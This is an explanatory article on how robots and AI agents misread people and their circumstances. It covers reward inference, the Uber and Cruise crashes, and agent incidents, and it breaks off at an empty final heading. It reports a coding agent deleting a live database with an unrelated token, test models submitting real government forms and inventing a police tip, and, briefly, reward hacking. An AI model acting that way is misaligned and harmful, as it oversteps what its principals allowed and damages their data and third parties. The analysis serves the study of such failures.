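# How AI systems misinterpret human intentions and their own situation

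## What does it mean for an AI system to misread its users or its situation?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal, such as a household robot or a language model that uses software tools over many steps. It chooses based on its belief state, which is what it currently takes to be true of its environment and itself, and on some estimate of what the people around it want. An agent misreads its situation or its users when it gets either of these wrong and acts sensibly given that mistake. An agent can also understand both correctly and fail to act accordingly, and in practice the two failures can be hard to tell apart.

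Suppose a woman tells her household robot to clear the table and goes upstairs. On the table are two plates, a mug and a half-finished jigsaw puzzle. The robot puts the crockery in the dishwasher and throws the puzzle in the bin. Several different mistakes could explain this. The robot may have mistaken the puzzle for rubbish, which is an error about its environment. It may have recognised the puzzle but wrongly concluded that nobody was home to ask, or that it was in a sales demonstration and the objects were props. Those are errors about its own circumstances. Or it may have understood both the puzzle and its situation but assumed that she only cared about having an empty table, which is an error about human goals. The result is the same in each case, but the fixes differ. For example, a better camera wouldn't help a robot that misunderstood what she wanted.

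Laboratory robots already face such choices. *Growing from Exploration* (2024) reproduces the log of a robot told to put the rubbish from a table into the bin and the useful objects on a shelf. The robot's language model wrote that papers are usually rubbish, then queried a vision system about which objects were rubbish. The vision system's written answer named only a plastic bottle, but the attached list of objects also included the paper. The model classified both as rubbish and began looking for the bin without checking whether anyone needed the paper.

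Notes like these are a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it acts or answers. Working through intermediate steps can improve a model's accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, adds that the steps can indicate how the model reached its answer. They are therefore evidence of the belief state, but they may not reflect it fully or accurately.

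Some of this trouble goes away if the robot looks more closely. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied a case similar to the jigsaw, in which a robot tidies a desk where someone has built an elaborate Lego car. The researchers photographed 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, and a language model wrote five possible ways of tidying each object. On average, annotators judged that 68% of the questions about which way was appropriate could not be answered from the overall photograph. The researchers therefore had a language model raise its own questions about each object and choose close-up views that might answer them. This method beat a version without questions or close-ups by 27.7% on average. Most of that gain seems to come from the questions, because the method beat a version that asked questions about only the original photograph by 6%, which was not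 statistically significant.

People who could see every photograph also fell short of a perfect score, and the annotators agreed only 67% of the time. The remaining shortfall looks less like an error about the environment, since two people can see the same Lego car and still disagree about what a tidy desk is. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) gives "clean the desk" as an example of an ambiguous order, because it could mean organising the items, wiping the surface, removing clutter or dusting. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a household test, removes some of this ambiguity in advance by giving the robot a memory of where the household keeps its things and expecting it to leave correctly placed objects alone.

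### The formal picture

The mathematics needs only a few symbols. Write *s* for the state of the world, including the agent's own circumstances, *a* for an action, and θ for what the person wants. A reward function, R(s, a; θ), is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and designers build or train the agent to score highly on it. The agent knows neither *s* nor θ for certain, so its belief state *b* assigns a probability to each combination of the two. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward:

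a* = argmaxₐ Σ b(s, θ) · R(s, a; θ)

For each action, the agent multiplies the reward in each case it considers possible by the probability of that case, then adds the results.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the uncertainty about θ its best-known form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot play a game with a shared payoff, and only the human knows the reward function. The researchers proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from the same set-up. Both players in the original game can see the state of the world, but a real robot has to estimate that as well, which is why the belief state above includes *s*.

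Suppose binning rubbish is worth 1 point, binning the owner's puzzle is worth −20, and leaving the pile alone is worth 0. If a robot is 97% sure the pile is rubbish, the expected value of binning it is 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 points, so the robot bins it. The break-even point is a little over 95%. An error about the environment would make the robot's 97% estimate wrong.

Suppose the robot can first call upstairs to the owner, which lowers its expected value by 0.1 whether or not she answers. Before that deduction, its expected value is 0.97 if she answers, because it then never bins a puzzle by mistake, and still 0.37 if she doesn't. Calling is worthwhile whenever the chance that she is at home exceeds one in six. A robot that wrongly believes the house is empty won't call, even though its view of the pile hasn't changed. A robot that mistakes the scene for a demonstration misreads its situation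 differently. It assumes the puzzles are props that nobody would miss, so it sets the loss of 20 near zero.

An error about goals changes the score itself. If the −20 were +1, throwing the pile away would earn the robot 1 point whatever the pile was. The robot would then have no reason to look closer or call upstairs, and it could describe the jigsaw accurately and still throw it away.

A language model's situational awareness is its knowledge of what it is, where it is running and what is happening to it. This includes evaluation awareness, which is the model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it.

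### How the reward estimate comes from people

Designers can rarely write θ down, so the agent has to estimate it. Reward inference means working out a person's reward function from their behaviour, corrections, choices or ratings. When the evidence is observed behaviour, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and produces behaviour. Every version of reward inference needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how a person's goals and beliefs produce what they do or say.

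Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single human model underlies much of the field. It treats each piece of evidence as a choice *c* from a set of options C, and makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

Here r(c) is the reward of whatever choice c leads to, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. This model of choice is called Boltzmann-rational. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function r given the choice c is proportional to P(c | r) times the prior probability of r.

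A surprising number of things count as choices on this view. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Jeon and colleagues point out that if shoes are in a neat row by the door, somebody lined them up and presumably wanted them that way. A half-finished jigsaw is similar evidence, because somebody put the pieces together. A robot with a decent model of humans would be slow to throw it away, even if nobody had ever mentioned puzzles.

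Training from human ratings is the case in which C has two members. People see two answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the model to score highly on it. This method uses the same formula, and therefore the same model of how people choose.

### Systematic error, noise and ignorance

Some mistakes about people or surroundings are of little theoretical interest because they are random. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that its average is generally assumed to be zero. Averaging therefore reduces random error, but it doesn't correct measurements made with a ruler that is a centimetre short.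 An agent's error is systematic in this sense when it recurs in one direction and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If a flickering camera causes an agent to mistake cardboard for a napkin one time in fifty, the error is random.

The jigsaw shows how such an error grows. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between two owners, one who wants a bare table and one who wants the puzzle left alone. Its human model assumes that she chose between saying "clear the table" and "clear the table but leave the puzzle", that the right order is worth one more point of reward than the wrong one, and that β = 2. The short order is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely from the owner who wants a bare table. After one evening, the robot's confidence that she wants a bare table rises from 50% to 88%, and after three evenings of the same order it exceeds 99.7%. But the real owner never thinks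 to mention the puzzle and would give the short order in either case, so her order is no evidence either way, and the robot's confidence should stay at 50% however many evenings pass. The robot is wrong about which options she considered, a risk that Jeon and colleagues flag for every choice set that nobody observes directly.

A robot that is 99.7% sure of a wrong belief is much more dangerous than one at 50%, which simply doesn't know. The robot at 50% can tell from its own uncertainty that a question is worth asking, but the robot at 99.7% no longer has that reason to ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots that should sometimes hold back, treats asking for clarification as the good response to "Put it where it belongs" when several objects are in view.

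*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives a general statistical result behind this, for cases where the truth lies outside everything a model allows. As data accumulate, belief concentrates near the allowed answer closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on how well one distribution matches another as a source of data. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that this "pseudo-true" answer may not be meaningful or desirable. This matters for an agent that serves people, because the hypothesis that best predicts what someone does can be a poor account of what she wants.

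Human-model misspecification occurs when real people behave in ways that a system's model of humans does not allow for. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans tested two human models on the example of Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and leaves it to the last day. The first model assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from random slips. After six days of her relaxing, it assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort it would take. When she finally did the task, the estimate only returned to about where it had started, because the model attributed the whole episode to unusually large slips. The second model also allowed for people who give too much weight to immediate effort, and with the same data it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

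### When the fault lies in the objective

An agent can also go wrong without any false belief about its situation or its users if its reward is misspecified, meaning that the written or learned reward function differs from what its designers want. A textbook example, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, is a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. It gets the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

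Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend; it is called reward hacking when it arises in training or tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides specification gaming into exploiting a flawed score, as the vacuum robot does, and exploiting a gap or bug in the environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A system that games its objective may fully understand what people wanted. A system can also behave in a way that looks safe because it misunderstands its environment, as happened in one test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

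Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score has no flaw. The agent learns a goal that fits its training situations but departs from the intended one in new situations. If every table in training held only dirty dishes, an agent would score the same whether it learned to "empty the table" or to "take away what the owner has finished with". An agent that learned the first goal would also clear away an unfinished jigsaw.

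### What it means for a machine to believe something

Saying that the robot believes the pile is rubbish need only mean that its behaviour responds in the right way to evidence about the pile. For example, if it sees the lid of the puzzle box, it stops reaching for the bin. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, traces the word "belief" to similar situations, in which a person finds something out and adjusts what they do and say. He thinks the word can be used with less caution as systems gain the means to perceive and act.

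Whether language models meet even this standard is an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each of several models 16 different prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% by chance, and did much worse for weaker models. The tests covered only one-off decisions, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the possibility that the degrees of belief researchers assign to models with existing techniques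 are generally false.

Smolin and Wilder also had two of the models reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly elicited a probability from each reasoning text. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the reasoning texts. A statement about what "the model" believed may therefore be true of one run but not another.

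## How do robots and vehicles misread people and their own state?

A driverless car logs how its software classified each object and where it expected that object to go. Investigators can therefore read much of the car's belief state directly, whereas researchers have to infer a language model's beliefs from its answers. Two crashes left especially full records. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car misjudged a person on the road, and in San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi misjudged what had just happened to the car itself.

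### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car reported no sensor failures. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. The problem was how the software predicted the movement of the objects it detected. It first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on that class, so it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where the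 object had been. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started a new one.

NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. All the classifications after the first came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
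|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
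| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until the last two lines, every prediction put her outside the car's path. Just after a change of class, the software treated her as a stationary object. If the label lasted a little longer, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling parallel to the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB traced to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. The right label would have helped only partly, because pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no assigned goal. The software could still project their path from their speed if it kept the pedestrian label from one moment to the next.

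A correct prediction would have left the car time to stop. About 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was about 243 feet from the point of impact. Uber capped the software's braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car could have stopped from 44.8 mph in about 140 feet.

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around an object it treated as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than the limits allowed. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2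 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

This design assumed that an attentive operator would watch the road and step in. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected it.

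According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to brake in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the crash. Uber reran the sensor data with a version from September 2018 and reported that it would have identified the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each fix contributed.

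Volvo's simpler, factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

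The San Francisco crash began at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car that was driving itself in the next lane. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data, but the investigation's findings about what the car did after the impact are unflattering to Cruise.

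Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car had correctly identified and tracked both, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a crash between them. Its planner checked whether either path would cross the car's own but did not account for what might follow if the Nissan hit her. The Nissan struck her at about 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, which Exponent calculated was also the last moment at which a braking request could have prevented contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

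The car's response then depended on where the impact was. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response in which the car pulled over to the outermost lane. The collision detection system located the impact using the most recent tracking data. Just before contact, the lidar sensors feeding this system detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the system recorded a side impact.

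Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

Evidence against the side-impact reading was available throughout. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the moment of impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. About 3.8 seconds after impact, the traction control system activated because her body was resisting the car's movement. At 5.8 seconds, the software inferred a mechanical or system fault because the left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others. This put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's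 category for malfunctions, which made it stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after impact, and its software still had no record of a person underneath.

To avoid this, the car needed accurate estimates of the woman's position and its own, and better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped. By the time of impact the car was no longer classifying her reliably, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did next, because the collision system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. In Tempe, by contrast, the software lost track of a pedestrian's path because it kept reclassifying her.

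Exponent also says that an alert human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. A driver who is unsure what the car has hit can stay stopped for that reason, whereas the Cruise car acted on a single wrong classification.

Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on 7 November 2023. NHTSA put the number of affected vehicles at 950. According to the filing, the error could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the software and said that Exponent's findings on the cause matched its own.

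### Robots that freeze

Both cars kept moving when they should have stopped. A robot in a crowd is prone to the opposite failure, stopping because it cannot find a safe way forward. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem.

One cause is that a robot's predictions of where people will be become less certain the further ahead they extend. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each person is half a metre across, and the robot's uncertainty about their position grows by half a metre on each side every second. After two seconds, each person could be anywhere in a band 2.5 metres wide, and the two bands can cover the whole corridor. When they do, a planner that avoids everywhere a person might be has no path through.

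*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains, drawing on earlier work, that a robot could know everyone's exact trajectory and still freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation between people and robots. Suppose the two people are walking side by side and taking up the whole corridor. If the robot edges to one side, they will probably move over and leave a gap. A planner that treats their paths as fixed won't find that gap, because it assumes they will keep blocking the corridor whatever the robot does.

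Some later systems try to avoid problem areas instead of modelling this cooperation. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, predict where pedestrians will walk, mark out a zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steer the robot around it. They report that the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios. This approach helps when there is a way around the zone, so it doesn't help much in the corridor.

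### Planning for how people will respond

Cars have the same difficulty. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that autonomous cars typically treat people as obstacles to stay clear of, and as a result may never manage to merge onto a highway or may get stuck at four-way stops. The alternative she describes treats the other driver as someone with a reward function of their own, who sees what the robot does and picks the best response to it:

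u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(u_R, u_H), over the human's possible actions u_H

u_R* = argmax R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)), over the robot's possible actions u_R

R_H and R_R are the total rewards of the human and the robot. For each plan it considers, the robot predicts how the human would respond, then chooses the plan with the best outcome given that response. It carries out the first step, observes the result, and plans again. The researchers estimated R_H in advance from human driving, using inverse reinforcement learning.

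Suppose a robot car can either merge in front of another car now or wait. Merging is worth 5 points to the robot and waiting is worth 0. In a collision, each side loses 100 points, and the other driver loses 1 point by slowing down. If the robot merges, the driver's best response is to slow down, so a planner that accounts for this response predicts a gain of 5 points and merges. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that the car behind will hold its speed and that merging will lose 100 points, so it waits.

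In a driving simulator, Dragan's group found that this planner earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles. It also produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. At an intersection where the robot did better if the human went first, it backed up, which made it safer for the human to go and worked as a signal.

The benefit depends on the other driver responding. With the numbers above, merging stops being worthwhile once there is about a 5% chance that the driver isn't looking and won't slow down. Uber's braking design failed in a similar way because it relied on an operator who wasn't watching. A robot that assumes people will make room is less likely to freeze, but it is more dangerous when they don't.

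Robots can limit some of the damage from mispredicting people by replanning often. In an online study that Dragan reports, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar, which assumed they would follow the best plan for the pair, though they often didn't. Pairs finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated after each target the person reached than when it kept to its original plan, even though both versions of the robot started with the same inaccurate model of human behavior.

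### Losing confidence in the model

Replanning corrects the robot's plan but doesn't change its model of the person. Fisac and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had the robot also track how well the model was working. They used the Boltzmann-rational model, whose reliability parameter β also serves as the robot's confidence in the model. The robot's prediction is narrow when β is high and spreads over many possible movements when β is low.

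The robot keeps a probability for each candidate value of β. Each time the person moves, it multiplies each probability by how likely that movement was under that value, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A high β becomes more probable when the person's movements fit the model and less probable when they don't.

Suppose a robot expects someone to walk straight to a door. At each step the person can go straight, left or right, and going straight earns one more point of reward than either alternative. The robot considers two values, β = 2 and β = 0, and starts out 80% confident in β = 2. If β = 2, the person goes straight with probability 0.79 and left with probability 0.11. If β = 0, each direction has probability 0.33. The person then steps left, perhaps to avoid a puddle that the robot hasn't detected. The robot's confidence in β = 2 falls to 56%, and after a second step left,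 to 29%.

At the start, the robot gave a 15% chance that the person's next step would be to the left. After the two sidesteps, it gives 27% for the left and the same for the right. If the robot avoids any place with more than a 20% chance of having the person in it, it now keeps clear of both sides. It only has to detect that its model has stopped predicting well, so it needs no information about the puddle. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter flying around a walking person.

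Uber's software had the data to make this kind of adjustment. It changed the woman's class several times in about a second, which was a good sign that none of its classes fitted her, but it started its prediction over after each change. A predictor that tracked its own reliability could have allowed for a wider range of movements, including straight across the road.

Lowering confidence widens the predictions, which brings back the freezing problem. It also can't reveal that a model is wrong if the model happens to predict well, which is a general problem with misspecified human models.

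### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases mostly concern Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from there. If so, the problem was one of perception. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that autumn, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. These repeated violations suggest a systematic error, which a single bad viewing angle would not explain well. Waymo filed a software recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

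During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. According to Waymo, its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what they were seeing, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. The robot with the jigsaw also did well to ask, but asking is less useful when a whole fleet does it at once, because each car has to wait longer for an answer.

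### Language models at the controls

Some robots now use a language model to decide what to do and leave the detailed movements to other software. *Butter-Bench* (October 2025), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical settings, examined the decision-making part. The researchers gave language models control of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and lidar, and asked the models to deliver butter in an office. The researchers split the job into parts, such as finding the delivered packages, working out which bag probably held the butter, noticing that the person who wanted it had moved, and waiting for confirmation that the person had picked it up. They chose simple hardware to keep failures of grip and balance out of the results.

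The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37%. People doing the same tasks averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning multi-step routes and at social understanding, which included waiting for the person to take the butter. They also lost track of the robot's position. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 kept turning in place while looking for the right bag until it was disoriented. A Google model trained specifically to reason about physical space did no better than its general-purpose counterpart.

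Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the 40% score, measured on 2025 systems, is weak evidence about current ones. Newer models may still make the same kinds of error even if their scores differ. A model that drives off before anyone has taken the butter may have detected the person correctly but applied the wrong criterion for a completed delivery.

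## How do software agents misread requests and the systems they work on?

A developer asks a coding agent to "get the login test passing again." The agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and call outside services. The developer hasn't specified the scope, so the agent could repair one function or rewrite the whole login system. She also hasn't said what authority the agent has, such as whether it may use a password it finds in a configuration file, or whether she accepts side effects like wiping the test database to get a clean run. Nor has she said when to stop, so the agent could finish when the test passes or go on to publish the change.

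Two developers could type exactly the same request even if one would be furious to lose the test database and the other wouldn't care. The request is then no evidence of whether deleting the database is acceptable, so the agent decides that purely from its prior, which consists of habits from training. These habits are often good, since most people do want a coding agent to leave unrelated files alone, but they fail when a developer or system is unusual.

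### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the public detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted just over a day later.

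By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a digital key that lets software give commands to another service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production data stored on the volume, the live data that customers depend on.

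Railway's version, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the command and on the lack of any way to undo it. The two accounts differ on other points:

- Crane wrote that the backups had gone too, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site backups and has since recovered all the data. Railway also told Live Science, for *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had restored the data, and Tom's Hardware reported the recovery as well.
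- Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process steered people towards a token with more access than they needed.

Each company had reasons to stress the other's mistakes. Crane's account is the main source for the agent's task, the credential mismatch and the rules in force.

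The agent apparently believed that deleting the volume would affect only staging, but that false belief explains only part of what happened. Suppose clearing the credential problem is worth 1 point and losing the production data is worth minus 1,000. An agent that is 95% sure the volume belongs to staging would lose about 49 points on average by deleting it. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure for deletion to be the better choice. So either the agent was almost certain of something it hadn't checked, or it gave far too little weight to the loss, and we can't tell which from the command alone.

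Even if the agent had been right about what the command would reach, it would have exceeded its authority, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS had also given it explicit rules, one of which, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. (Git is software that programmers use to track changes to code.) Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, but almost any developer would take the rule to cover something so much worse. Even when a rule is explicit, an agent still has to work out how far it extends.

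When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. It then listed the principles it had broken. This answer, which news coverage called a confession, is weak evidence of the agent's reasons. By then the conversation contained the command, the rules and a question about what had gone wrong, and a language model can write a plausible explanation from these whether or not the guess influenced what it did. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, which could also explain the apologetic tone. The session log could confirm that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not what it believed about staging.

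Reasoning that the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane quotes only the later answer. Investigators could also rerun the agent from just before the command with one change, such as a clear label marking the volume as production. The false belief probably mattered if the agent then stopped, but if it deleted the volume anyway, the problem would be what it thought it was allowed to do.

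Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the limits. He wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Railway chose a different fix. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says volumes deleted through the API are now kept just as long. The delay doesn't make the agent's beliefs more accurate, but it gives people time to notice a mistake and reverse it.

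### Forms on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several cases in which Claude models submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. Anthropic does not name the affected organisations and says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It considers them much less severe than the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which models broke into real systems during security exercises.

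In one test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the copy sometimes failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, and that the model then submitted the real form on the government's website several times. The model may have mistaken the real form for the practice one, or it may have known the difference and treated any completed form as success. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that a model which can't finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. If that applies here, the model may have had no false belief about the website and only misjudged which substitutes the testers would accept.

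NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. It is unclear whether they came from the same test.

A second test shows a mistake about the environment more clearly. The testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because, according to Search Engine Journal, it expected another confirmation page. The model seems to have understood the instruction but was wrong about which page it was on. Many websites show a summary page after the user presses a button marked "submit", so the expectation was reasonable, though wrong for this site. The repeated submissions are more worrying than a single one would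 be, because each produced evidence that no further page was coming. But if they happened in separate runs, the model probably had no record of the earlier ones.

In the third case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a police website's page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July the model used the page's form to send a tip. It wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The testers had told the model not to log in, create accounts, share personal information or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't told it not to submit forms.

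Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, based on the transcript, thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though Anthropic says further analysis could change this view. The tip partly supports this reading. In it, the model asked the police to get in touch if the information was useful, but left the name and contact fields blank. Someone trying to plant a false lead would probably have made it easier to follow up. If Anthropic is right, the model misunderstood its situation and treated a live police form as a place to put sample text. The list of prohibitions also had a gap, but a human tester would hardly need a rule against inventing a murder witness.

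The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it. The police call the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A misreading like this can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody has a reason to check what the agent believed when its false tip is in a spam folder. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, was obvious within minutes because customers depended on the data.

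Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the company says its tests could have specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic filters. For now, it has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic also warns that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives. That warning applies to both the explanation about an expected confirmation page and Cursor's apology.

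### What agents gain by asking

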